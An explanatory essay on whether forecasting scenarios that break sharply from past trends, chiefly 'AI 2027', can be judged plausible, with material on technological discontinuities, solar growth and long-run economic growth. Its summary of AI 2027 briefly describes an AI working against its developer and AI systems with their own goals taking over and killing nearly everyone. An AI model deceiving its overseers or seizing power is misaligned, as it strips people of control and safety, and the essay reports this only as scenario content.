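# Can a Scenario That Breaks Sharply from Past Trends Be Checked for Plausibility? The Case of AI Forecasting

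## What a trend-breaking scenario is and what checking it means

A scenario is a connected, dated account of one way the future could go. Governments, companies and research groups write scenarios to prepare for several possible futures, or to work out in detail what a belief about the future implies. Many scenarios stay close to past trends in population, output or technology. Others contain a trend break, which is a lasting departure of some measured quantity from its past path. In a few of these, the break is so large and so early that within three or four years the world described has little in common with the present one. Readers want to know whether such a scenario could happen, and it is not obvious how to check.

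*AI 2027* is a much-discussed recent example of a trend-breaking scenario. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work and wrote most of the content with Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, and Thomas Larsen, who had worked on AI safety. Romeo Dean contributed the forecasts of computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable. The text covers 2025 and 2026 in steps of several months and 2027 month by month.

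The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI systems mainly to speed up AI research. It depends on research feedback, in which AI speeds up AI research and the research produces better AI, which speeds up research further. In early 2026, OpenBrain makes a week and a half's worth of algorithmic progress (better training methods rather than more computing power) in one week. The speed-up is threefold by January 2027, tenfold by June and about fiftyfold by September. The story also places four milestones in 2027.

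| Milestone | What the system can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The work of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for every cognitive task in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
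| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks evidence that the newest system is working against OpenBrain, and the story splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain races on, AI systems with goals of their own come to run government and industry, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and moves to a safer design, and humans stay in charge. The team wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, that they added the other because they wanted to see what success would require and worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. They also tried to write a happy ending that depended less on luck, but could not make one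 seem realistic.

*AI 2027* did not claim that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year (the mode), but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median in April 2025 for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches human experts across intellectual work) was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031.

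The mode of a forecast can be years earlier than its median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 14% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 7% in 2031, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 19%. The cumulative chance reaches 49% by the end of 2030 and 56% by the end of 2031, so the median falls in 2031. The forecaster can therefore sincerely call 2027 the most likely year and still bet heavily against AGI arriving that year.

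The gap in the authors' case has a duller cause as well. Kokotajlo's median was still 2027 when drafting began in January 2024. It had slipped to 2028 by the time of publication, and, as Lifland told AXRP, moving the story's dates would have meant a great deal of rewriting. When the group brought out a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers compared the old modal year with the new model's output at median settings, which exaggerated the change. (Critics have attacked the original timeline model, and by November 2025 Kokotajlo himself thought events were running somewhat slower than the story; both are separate matters from what the story claimed.)

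### Scenario, forecast and projection

A forecast gives a probability, or a best estimate with a range, for something that people can later observe, such as Kokotajlo's even odds of AGI by 2028. A projection calculates what follows if certain assumptions hold, as when a statistician runs today's birth and death rates forward for thirty years. The calculation can be correct even if the population turns out differently because the birth rate changed. A scenario has to connect events into a sequence that a reader can follow and dispute, but it doesn't need a probability or a formula.

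Official scenario writers tend to insist that scenarios are not predictions. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, GO-Science, describes five futures, calls them "not predictions" and treats estimating their likelihood as out of scope. One of the five, Take-Off, has AI outperforming expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030, a break from past trends on roughly the scale of *AI 2027*. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), also offers five scenarios, which the centre chose partly for their diversity. Each has two endings and a list of its assumptions.

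*AI 2027* is harder to classify. Its stated goal is "predictive accuracy", which is a forecaster's goal. For 2025 and 2026 it relies heavily on extending straight lines for computing power, algorithms and test scores, which is close to projection. From 2027 it bends those lines upward to allow for AI speeding up AI research, and it comes with a warning that this part is much less grounded. In the story, AI takes a year to go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans, but the writers thought it could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. In the foreword to a later edition, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) said they had repeatedly asked what would happen next until they had a finished story they found plausible, and admitted that "much of this is guesswork". A critic therefore has to decide whether to criticise the projection or the story. A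 wrong extrapolation for 2026 would count against the projection, but the story could be wrong about a theft of AI models without affecting it.

### What "plausible" can mean

Plausibility is the usual standard for scenarios, but the literature on it is confused. In *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, van der Helm (2006) complained that professional futures researchers use the three words interchangeably. In *Understanding "plausibility"*, Urueña (2019) found that writers agree a scenario needs plausibility but not on what the word means or how to apply it. Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, distinguished plausibility from probability, consistency and desirability, and counted a scenario as sufficiently plausible when there is enough evidence to regard it as "occurrable". Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility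 and probability in scenario planning*, traced the history of plausibility and probability and objected to making planners choose between them.

Ordinary readers may not distinguish "plausible" from "probable". *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that simulated a planning exercise about either further waves of coronavirus or the British housing market. Participants had to give extreme high and low values for outcomes such as the number of deaths. Some had to give extreme values that were still "probable", some values that were still "plausible", and others "surprising" ones. Answers from the "probable" and "plausible" groups did not differ significantly, and only the word "surprising" produced more extreme answers. So when an author calls a scenario plausible and means only that it could happen,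 many readers will probably think it is likely.

Here, a scenario is plausible if it could happen given what is known, which is a weaker claim than any stated probability. But people who call a scenario plausible may mean any of four things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The weakest claim is that the scenario is possible. The philosopher Nordmann, in *(Im)Plausibility²*, ranks the kinds of possibility. A mountain of gold the size of Manhattan contradicts neither logic nor physics, but nobody could build one. A tunnel under the Atlantic may be within human capability but may still be unfeasible with existing money, law and infrastructure. Checking whether a scenario is possible means comparing the quantities it requires with known limits. *AI 2027* has the world's AI data centres drawing 38 gigawatts in 2026, and an engineer can compare that with the power stations and chip factories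 that exist or are under construction. Failing this check rules a scenario out, though passing it establishes rather little.

A scenario can also be plausible in the sense that it is consistent, meaning all its parts could be true together. For its first set of AI scenarios, GO-Science took five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Analysts compared each outcome with every other and discarded combinations that were incoherent or implausible. That left 13, from which experts picked five. This check needs no historical data, but a consistent scenario can still be false.

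Perhaps more often, "plausible" means that something similar has happened before. The evidence is then historical, and it is less secure than it looks. Nordmann points out that horse-drawn buses once carried the public through every large city, yet it would be implausible to expect them back. Nor does a lack of precedent rule an event out, since anything that happens for the first time has none. *AI 2027* concedes that its own subject lacks precedent, likening its task to predicting the course of a third world war, "except that it's an even larger departure from past case studies".

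Finally, "plausible" can mean likely, and checking that takes probabilities, whether from a model, a panel of forecasters or market prices. Detailed stories do badly by this standard, because every added detail is one more thing that can fail to happen. Lifland told AXRP that the team had aimed for as much plausibility as the level of detail allowed, and that they gave the particular goals their fictional AIs end up with a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the story as a whole too calm. If some drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, it most likely won't happen in any given month, so a writer following this rule would leave it out of a two-year story. But the chance of at least one such event in 24 months is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

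When a scenario is set after a break from past trends, these judgements have two layers, which is where the "squared" in Nordmann's title comes from. The first is whether, for example, a world with automated AI researchers is a credible successor to the present one. The second is whether, in such a world, China would steal the leading company's model. A reader may find the theft believable but the world it happens in absurd. Nordmann doubts that experts can settle such compound claims at all.

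### Growth rates, doubling times and kinds of break

Talk of trends needs a little arithmetic. A quantity that grows at a constant rate *g* each year multiplies by (1 + *g*)ᵗ over *t* years. Its doubling time is

ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Modest-looking differences in the rate become very large differences in the result.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 10 years (start = 1) |
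|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 4.0 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

The last row shows the usual threshold for explosive growth, which is world output growing by about 30% a year, roughly ten times its recent rate.

The same reasoning can be used in reverse to calculate a doubling time from two measurements. GO-Science cites time horizons for the best models from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. The figure rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or 7.5 doublings, in 23 months, which gives a doubling time of about three months. However, an estimate from two points depends heavily on each of them. If the first figure had been 8 minutes, the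 doubling time would have been three and a half months.

Analysts usually plot such series on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances up the page stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth, or growth by a constant percentage, appears as a straight line on this scale, and faster growth makes the line steeper. On an ordinary scale, every exponential curve seems to shoot up near its right-hand edge, whatever its rate, so a reader can easily mistake the continuation of an old trend for the start of a new one.

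Superexponential growth is growth whose percentage rate itself rises, so doubling times shrink and the line on the logarithmic chart curves upward. *AI 2027* relies on a pattern of this kind. It cites a time horizon that doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that, and considers what happens if the trend keeps speeding up. In a simple example, the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so the doublings take 10, 9, 8.1 years and so on. The whole infinite series sums to 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 years, which means the curve reaches infinity in a century. No real quantity can do that, so every superexponential trend must eventually turn into something else, and a forecast that uses one depends on when that happens. Early on, the curve is hard to tell from a plain exponential. After three doublings it is less than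 three years ahead of one that doubles every ten years, a difference that noisy data can easily hide.

A trend can break in its level or in its growth rate. In a break in level, the quantity jumps and then resumes its old rate of growth, so on a logarithmic chart the line steps up and continues parallel to its old path. In a break in growth rate, the slope of the line changes, with or without a jump. If an economy has been growing at 2% a year, a one-off gain of 10% leaves it permanently 10% above its old path. If growth instead rises from 2% to 3%, the economy takes almost ten years to get 10% above the old path, but after fifty years it is 63% above it and the gap is still widening.

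It is hard to tell a break in level from a break in growth rate while it is under way, because a single year of 12% growth fits either. A burst of rapid growth that runs out also leaves a break in level. *AI 2027* gives an example in which the cost of training a model of a given quality has been halving every year, and automated research then goes a hundred times faster. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days, but only five to ten times before hitting diminishing returns and hard limits. The result would be a 32-fold to 1,000-fold fall in about five weeks at most, followed by a plateau, which would appear as a step on a chart with one point a year.

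### Why past trends cannot settle the matter

A trend-breaking scenario fails the most obvious check, comparison with the past trend, but every real break would have failed it too. An accurate account of nineteenth-century industry written in 1750 would have conflicted with everything then known about how fast economies grow.

Suppose, for illustration, that people write a hundred scenarios that break sharply from past trends, and five come true. A checker who rejects every scenario that departs from trend will be right 95 times but will miss all five that come true. Comparing a scenario with past trends can show that it belongs to a class whose members seldom come true, which is a good reason to ask for strong evidence, but it can't show which scenarios in that class are more likely than others.

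Informal judgement has the same weakness. Derbyshire and colleagues review earlier research in which people judged a story's plausibility by how well it fitted what they already knew. They argue that the concept of plausibility therefore works against surprises, although discontinuous jumps are common. Nordmann comes close to accepting this consequence. He argues that anyone judging claims about a transformed future must first reduce them to claims about current trends, and he suspects that many would not survive the reduction, "and perhaps none should". This requirement is a good check on idle speculation, but applied strictly it would leave planners unable to take any discontinuity seriously until it had begun. *AI 2027* at least partly meets the requirement, because its break is supposed to grow out of trends in computing and software that anyone can measure today. Whether those trends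 could produce such a break is a question about AI research that the historical growth of the economy does not settle.

Judging whether a break from past trends is credible therefore takes more evidence than the break itself. The first step is to measure its size, because "unprecedented" can describe a growth rate slightly above the record or one ten times higher. The choice of history matters nearly as much, because a scenario that looks absurd compared with the last fifty years of output may look less so compared with the last ten thousand, or with the record of particular technologies. An analyst can then test the proposed cause, which for AI means asking whether research feedback would be strong enough to produce the changes the scenario describes. The analyst can also work out whether the economy in the scenario would have enough chips, electricity, workers and investment, though gross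 domestic product may reflect a technological break late or poorly. Market prices and expert forecasts show what other people expect, some of them with money at stake. Close reading can reveal contradictions, or a chain of events so long that the whole scenario is improbable even if each step is plausible. Once the scenario's early dates have passed, readers can compare its predictions with what happened.

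## Measuring the size of a departure from trend

To measure a break from trend, an analyst takes a dated number from the scenario, such as world output in 2030, and finds a historical series for the same quantity. The analyst fits a trend to the series, extends it to that date, and converts the gap between the trend and the scenario's number into a unit that also works for other quantities. The analyst then compares this gap with past departures from trend.

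It is often hard to extract a number from a scenario. *AI 2027* dates its milestones to the month, but they describe what AI systems can do, and no statistical office keeps a time series of those abilities. An analyst can use an ordinary quantity in the text, such as the power that data centres draw, or convert a milestone into something measurable. Converting a milestone adds the analyst's own assumptions, so a reader who dislikes the result can fairly blame those assumptions instead of the scenario.

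### Years of progress at the old rate

Percentages make a poor common unit. Thirty per cent more solar electricity is roughly a normal year's growth, while 30% more world output in a single year would be extraordinary. A better question is how long the old trend would have taken to cover the same ground. Suppose the trend would put a quantity at level *T* on the scenario's date, and the quantity normally grows at a rate *g*. It would reach a higher level *L* after *n* more years, where *T*(1 + *g*)ⁿ = *L*. Solving for *n* gives

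years of progress at the old rate = ln(*L* / *T*) / ln(1 + *g*)

One economic model of AI, described later, produces a GDP 32% above its expected path. If normal growth is 2% a year, that gap equals ln 1.32 / ln 1.02 = 0.278 / 0.0198, or about 14 years of normal growth. This means the economy is as large as the old trend would have made it 14 years later. A GDP 8.3% above the path is about 4 years ahead.

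The number of years depends heavily on *g*. The same 32% equals 28 years of progress if normal growth is 1%, but only nine if it is 3%. As normal growth approaches zero, the measure goes to infinity, so even a small change in a stagnant series can count as thousands of years of progress. In a fast-growing series, a very large change can count as only a short period. A level twice as high as the trend represents 35 years of progress for an economy growing at 2%, but only seven months for AI time horizons if they double every seven months.

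A gap also means little without its date. If growth changes from *g* to a new rate *h* and stays there, the lead after *t* years is

*t* × [ln(1 + *h*) / ln(1 + *g*) − 1]

An economy that moves from 2% to 3% growth is five years ahead of its 2% trend after a decade and 25 years ahead after five decades, even though its growth rate has not changed again. With explosive growth of 30%, the economy grows as much in one year as it would in about 13 years at 2%. It therefore gets about 12 years further ahead each year, and is a century ahead after just over eight years.

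### How often technologies have jumped

Whether 14 years is a lot depends on how often gaps that large have occurred. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked at other technologies for a baseline to judge whether AI was likely to advance in sudden leaps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) is by Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*.

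AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies whose progress might have jumped. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. For each candidate they looked for something measurable, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day, and set the candidate aside if they couldn't find data. They ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas.

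At each point in a series, a researcher decided what the trend had been so far, usually a straight line or growth by a constant percentage. The researcher then calculated how many years of progress at that rate the new point represented and subtracted the years that had actually passed. In the group's example, a quantity was at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year, but an invention has now raised it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same procedure gives the logarithmic formula above. The group called a discontinuity of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large. If the researcher also judged that the earlier trend had been clear enough for the new point to be a real departure, they called the discontinuity "robust".

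AI Impacts found 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events produced all of these. Five of the ten were:

| Event | Quantity | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
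| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

Some famous inventions did not cause a large discontinuity. Penicillin did not cause one of even ten years in American deaths from syphilis, and neither did AlexNet, a 2012 neural network, in the error rate for image recognition. Chess programs improved without a substantial jump from 1984 to 2018. The growth rate of book production did change after the printing press arrived, with the doubling time falling from 104 years to 43.

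A search for jumps can easily understate breaks of that kind. Suppose world output went from growing at 2% a year to growing at 30%. Under AI Impacts' rules, annual data would show two discontinuities of about 12 years each and then no more, because the researchers treat the faster pace as the new trend after two in a row. Data for every tenth year of the same economy would show a single discontinuity of more than 120 years.

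On average, each trend had 0.001 large, robust discontinuities per year. Used as a base rate, this would give a three-year scenario about a 0.3% chance of containing one in any particular trend. But the researchers deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, and they describe their results as at best a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Pooling all the years of all the trends instead gives a rate of around 0.02%, mainly because some series include thousands of years with hardly any data. The count also grew as the researchers kept searching. When AI Impacts published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the group had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years and called them rare.

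I don't think the base rate can be defended by arguing that people also suspect AI of jumping, which would make a sample of suspected technologies the right comparison. People suggested things like the cotton gin with two centuries of hindsight, which they don't have for AI.

 A fair test would need a list of technologies that people expected to cause a jump beforehand, including the ones that went nowhere.

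Discontinuities are also more common in some types of quantity than in others. Of the 88 discontinuities, 73 came from just 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships or the height of buildings. Six trends in how well a product did its main job produced two in total. A builder who wants a record in one feature can accept a higher cost and less comfort and usefulness to get it, but GDP combines a vast number of products, most of which won't jump in the same year. AI Impacts' counts therefore probably overstate the chance of a jump in total output.

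*AI 2027*'s *Takeoff Forecast* estimates that, at roughly the pace of research without AI's help, it would take 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, and another 95 years to reach artificial superintelligence. In the scenario, these steps take three months and one month. Together they amount to 114 years of progress in four months, which AI Impacts would class as a large discontinuity. However, the forecast's 80% interval for the second step runs from 2.4 years to a million years, so the break could be anywhere from modest to larger than any in AI Impacts' collection. These are also years of AI research, so they aren't directly comparable to 14 years of GDP growth.

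### Testing energy scenarios against past deployment

Climate research comes closest to having an established practice of checking scenarios this way. Scenarios that limit global warming need low-carbon technologies to expand many times over, and since at least 2008 critics have objected that changes on this scale have no precedent.

Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2012), in *Future capacity growth of energy technologies*, tested the objection. They took eight technologies that spread during the twentieth century, including oil refineries, nuclear power, cars and compact fluorescent light bulbs, and compared them with six ways of generating electricity in eight scenarios running to 2100. New technologies tend to follow an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The team fitted each one with a logistic function:

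*y* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*b*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *y* is cumulative capacity, *K* is the level at which growth stops, *b* is the steepness of the curve and *t*₀ is its midpoint. The time a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of *K* is ln 81 / *b*. Because the energy system has grown so much, the team divided *K* by the world's or region's energy use at the midpoint of each curve. This gave each technology two measures, one of how far it spread and one of how long that took.

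The historical technologies fell close to a single line, with those that spread further taking longer. On the fitted line, a tenfold increase in extent corresponded to about 15 more years. Surprisingly, nearly all the scenario technologies lay on the slow side of this line. Nuclear power had historically taken 19 years to go from 10% to 90% worldwide, but in the scenarios it took more than 85. To match the historical line, it would have had to spread about a thousand times further or take half as long.

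By this test, the scenarios were too slow, although critics had attacked them as too fast. Wilson and colleagues treated the result with caution because it rested on only eight points and the difference shrank when they compared the scenarios only with past power stations. They suspected that the computer models behind the scenarios limited growth too strictly. An S-curve can't be fitted reliably until growth has begun to slow, so the team had to leave technologies that were still growing exponentially, including solar power, out of the historical sample. The sample also consists of technologies that succeeded, which makes past growth look faster than it would if failures were included.

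Other researchers have reached different conclusions. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Low-Carbon Scenarios Using Historical Energy Transitions Analysis*, Napp and colleagues (2017) applied a version of the same test to other scenarios. They found that wind power in those scenarios spread significantly further in a given time than some earlier energy technologies had, even with growth capped at 20% a year. In *The feasibility of climate action*, Jewell and Cherp (2023) list eight comparisons of past and future energy transitions. Four support the claim that the scenarios are too fast, two contradict it and two have mixed results.

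Jewell and Cherp propose a more careful procedure, which they call constructing a feasibility space. The analyst first defines the target case, for example a certain fall in coal's share of Asian electricity within ten years, and collects past episodes of the same kind. After scaling these so that large and small systems are comparable, the analyst plots them against whatever seems to have affected their speed, such as the size of the electricity system or the growth of demand. The analyst then checks whether the target case falls in an area of the plot with many precedents, a few or none, and considers whether anything special about the case justifies a different conclusion from the one the precedents suggest. A target without precedent isn't ruled out, but the analyst needs to explain why this time would be different.

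Their check of an Australian plan to replace coal with wind and solar power shows how much judgement this takes. The planned decline in coal resembles Britain's in 1988–98 and 2007–17, and the decline of oil-fired power in France in 1974–84. That resemblance alone doesn't establish that the plan is feasible. Britain's decline stalled between those two periods, and the later part happened while electricity demand was shrinking. France relied mainly on new nuclear plants. The Australian plan involves neither falling demand nor nuclear power.

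### Solar power overtakes its precedents

In *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (2021), Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues used national records to judge global scenarios. They studied the 60 largest electricity markets, fitted S-curves where growth had become steady, and measured the fastest growth each country had achieved. They expressed growth as the yearly increase in wind or solar generation as a share of total electricity supply. The maximum averaged 0.8% of supply a year for onshore wind and 0.6% for solar.

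Yet in half of the scenarios compatible with 1.5°C of warming, solar grew by more than 1.4% a year worldwide, and in a quarter it grew by more than 3.3%. The Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, the researchers' own summary of the work, reports that large countries had rarely exceeded 1.1%, the rate in Japan. Chile, the fastest country, had reached only 1.8%. Countries that started later had not grown faster. The team concluded that climate scenarios were overestimating how fast wind and solar power could feasibly grow.

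Four years later, solar power grew faster worldwide, relative to total electricity, than it had in Chile. Solar generation rose by 636 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, to 2,778 TWh, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). That increase was 2.0% of world electricity demand, which was 31,779 TWh that year according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). The comparison is rough, because it sets a single record year against the peak of a fitted curve. Still, the world had reached a pace that no large country had managed at the time of the team's study, and that pace was faster than in at least half of the scenarios. The quarter of scenarios with growth above 3.3% still look very fast.

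Later work by some of the same researchers suggests what went wrong. In 2021 they had found that most countries with steady growth were already past their peak rate. *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) found that growth often comes in pulses, as governments change subsidies, market rules or land-use regulations. In Greece, the Netherlands, Australia and China, wind or solar power grew faster after the first pulse than during it. A ceiling based on those countries' maximum growth rate, measured after the first pulse, would have been too low.

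Extending a straight line is a simpler kind of caution, and it fails with solar power too. From 2015 to 2022, solar generation rose from 256 to 1,333 TWh, an average of 154 TWh a year. Continuing at that rate would have given about 1,795 TWh in 2025, but actual generation was 55% higher. A new forecast starting from 2024 and using the larger average increase of the previous two years would have given about 2,550 TWh for 2025, still too low. Jewell and Cherp acknowledge that forecasters also failed to predict how the cost of solar panels would change.

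Extending the exponential trend would have given a much better forecast for 2025, but the trend can't continue for long. At its average growth rate since 2015, about 27% a year, solar power would produce more electricity by around 2035 than the world used in 2025. Jakhmola and colleagues point out that a curve fitted to early data can miss the coming slowdown and overshoot, and that one fitted just after a slowdown can miss the next pulse of growth. The final level of an S-curve is especially hard to estimate, and the estimate often changes substantially as new data come in.

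Their own model is meant to avoid this problem. It simulates 13,000 worlds, each with 150 countries that adopt a technology at different times, and learns how early national growth relates to the global outcome. Using data only up to 2015, it projected that onshore wind would supply 7.8% of the world's electricity in 2023; the actual share was 7%. For solar power in 2030, the central projection is 12.3%, with the middle half of outcomes between 10.6% and 14.8%. But solar already met about 8.7% of demand in 2025, after gaining 1.8 percentage points that year. If it repeated that gain every year, it would reach almost 18% by 2030. The projection could still be right, but only if solar's annual gains soon become much smaller.

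### How the analyst's choices change the answer

The same event can look enormous or trivial depending on what the analyst decides before calculating anything.

| Choice | Event | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series | Eiffel Tower, 1889 | About 10,000 years, against the tallest structures ever built | 54 years, against the tallest then standing |
| Shape of trend | *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of 1858 | About 400 years, if ships had been growing exponentially | 11 or 13 years, if their growth had been accelerating towards infinity |
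| Start date | AI time horizons, February 2026 | 2.5 years, on the trend from 2019 to 2024 | 7 months, on the faster trend from 2024 |
| Scale | Solar generation, 2025 | 6.4 years, on a straight line from 2015 to 2022 | Six weeks, on an exponential curve through the same points |

The first two rows come from AI Impacts. The Eiffel Tower's figure of 10,000 years is so large mostly because the pyramids set a height record so early that the all-time record barely rose for thousands of years afterwards. Dividing the tower's jump in height by that near-zero growth rate gives a very large number of years.

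AI time horizons doubled about 7.5 times in the 23 months to February 2026. On a trend starting in 2019, with a doubling every seven months, that much progress should have taken 52 months, so it came two and a half years early. On a trend starting in 2024, with a doubling every four months, it should have taken 30 months, so it came seven months early. Both calculations are correct, so a critic can use the first to call the progress a sharp break, and a defender can use the second to call it a mild acceleration.

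In the solar row, both forecasters use the same two data points. The one who draws a straight line on an ordinary chart finds solar power more than six years ahead of schedule, while the one who draws it on a logarithmic chart finds almost no departure from the trend, because solar power grew by about 27% a year both before and after 2022.

The choice of region has a similar effect. Wind power has grown by as much as 2.6% of electricity supply a year in Ireland, but The Breakthrough Institute gives about 1.5%, Britain's rate, as the most that large countries normally achieve. A scenario in which wind grows by 2% of supply a year worldwide is therefore about a third above the figure for large countries but well below Ireland's. Large countries resemble the world more closely, but there are too few of them to show the extremes that small countries reach. The problem is greater for AI scenarios.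 *AI 2027* describes research at one company going fifty times faster, which would be a huge break from trend for that company but might hardly show in world output that year.

An analyst can guard against this by choosing the series, start date, curve and region before doing the calculation, and by also publishing the results for reasonable alternatives. If a scenario is decades ahead of trend under all of these choices, it is a huge break regardless of which the analyst prefers. If the gap ranges from six weeks to six years, as it does for solar power, the disagreement is about which past trend to extend.

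## Which history to compare with

Suppose a scenario has world output growing by 30% a year in the early 2040s. That is about fifteen times the rate at which American output per person has grown since 1870, and nothing in that record comes near it. But a simple curve fitted to world output since farming began reaches 30% growth at about that time. The two comparisons use different reference classes (sets of past cases to compare a new one with), and much of the disagreement about whether AI could transform the economy comes from people using different ones.

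### 150 years at 2%

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson asked whether explosive growth could happen before 2100. He began with the United States, which economists usually treat as the frontier, because a poorer country can grow fast for decades by adopting what richer ones already use. American output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. That growth is close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart and amounts to a nearly twentyfold increase over 150 years.

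Strategists at the asset manager BlackRock concluded that steam, electricity and the digital revolution had all failed to lift US growth permanently above its 2% trend, according to a late 2025 Reuters column carried by Zawya. Growth rose above the trend for a while in the late nineteenth century and again in the 1990s, but returned to it both times. The strategists thought AI might do better because it could speed up invention itself, but they called this "a tall order".

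In a reference class of steam, electricity and computing, none of the three shows up as a rise in growth on a chart that begins in 1870. That start date makes the record look worse than it should, because steam engines were in use long before then. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, puts growth in income per person at 0.5% a year at the start of the nineteenth century and 2% at the end. The chart leaves out much of that rise, so it is a poor test of steam's effect. It also can't distinguish an invention that did nothing for growth from one that kept growth from falling. If growth would have faded to 1% without electricity, then electricity mattered a great deal, but the chart would look the same.

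### Ten thousand years of acceleration

Over longer periods, growth has not been steady. Kremer assembled estimates of world population going back to one million BC. Most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, so population is a reasonable stand-in for output before then.

| Date | World population | Growth per year from then on | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 15,000 years |
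| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% | 1,240 years |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 280 years |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% | 120 years |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 34 years |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 38 years |

World output follows a similar pattern. According to Davidson, its growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. A naive extrapolation would put the rate at 30% within a few decades.

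Kremer explained the acceleration with two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, so the level of technology, *A*, grows at a rate proportional to population, *p*:

growth rate of *A* = *g* × *p*

where *g* is research productivity per person. The second assumption comes from Malthus. Whenever better technology raises incomes above a certain level, population grows until incomes fall back, so population growth is a fixed multiple of technology growth. Together these make the growth rate of population proportional to population itself.

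The proportionality held up well for most of history. In Kremer's data, each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more population growth per year, and this relationship accounts for 92% of the variation. He also found that among societies isolated from one another, those that started with more people had faster technological change. But the relationship was already failing when he wrote. For 1980 it gives growth of 2.3% a year, but actual growth was 1.8%.

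### Why the curve reaches infinity

A more general version of the equation lets the growth rate of output, *y*, rise with output by more or less than proportionally:

growth rate of *y* = *s* × *y*^*B*

Here *s* is a constant and *B* sets how strongly size affects growth. With *B* = 0, growth is exponential. Kremer's simple model has *B* = 1. Any *B* above zero gives superexponential growth that becomes infinite at a finite date, for the following reason. Each time *y* doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^*B*, so the next doubling takes only 1/2^*B* as long. As in the earlier example of shrinking doubling times, the total is finite: if *B* = 1 and the first doubling takes 20 years, infinity comes after 40. Solving the equation gives the same result in one line:

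*y*(*t*) = (*y*₀^(−*B*) − *sBt*)^(−1/*B*)

The bracket shrinks steadily and hits zero when *t* = 1/(*B* × the starting growth rate), at which point *y* is infinite.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used world output since 10,000 BC to estimate *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. He also added random shocks at every moment, so the model produces many possible histories. The economy explodes by 3000 BC in some runs and still hasn't by AD 5000 in others. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years. Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, reports that the same model gives even odds of 30% annual growth by 2043. By this standard, a scenario with explosive growth in the 2030s is early but hardly an outlier.

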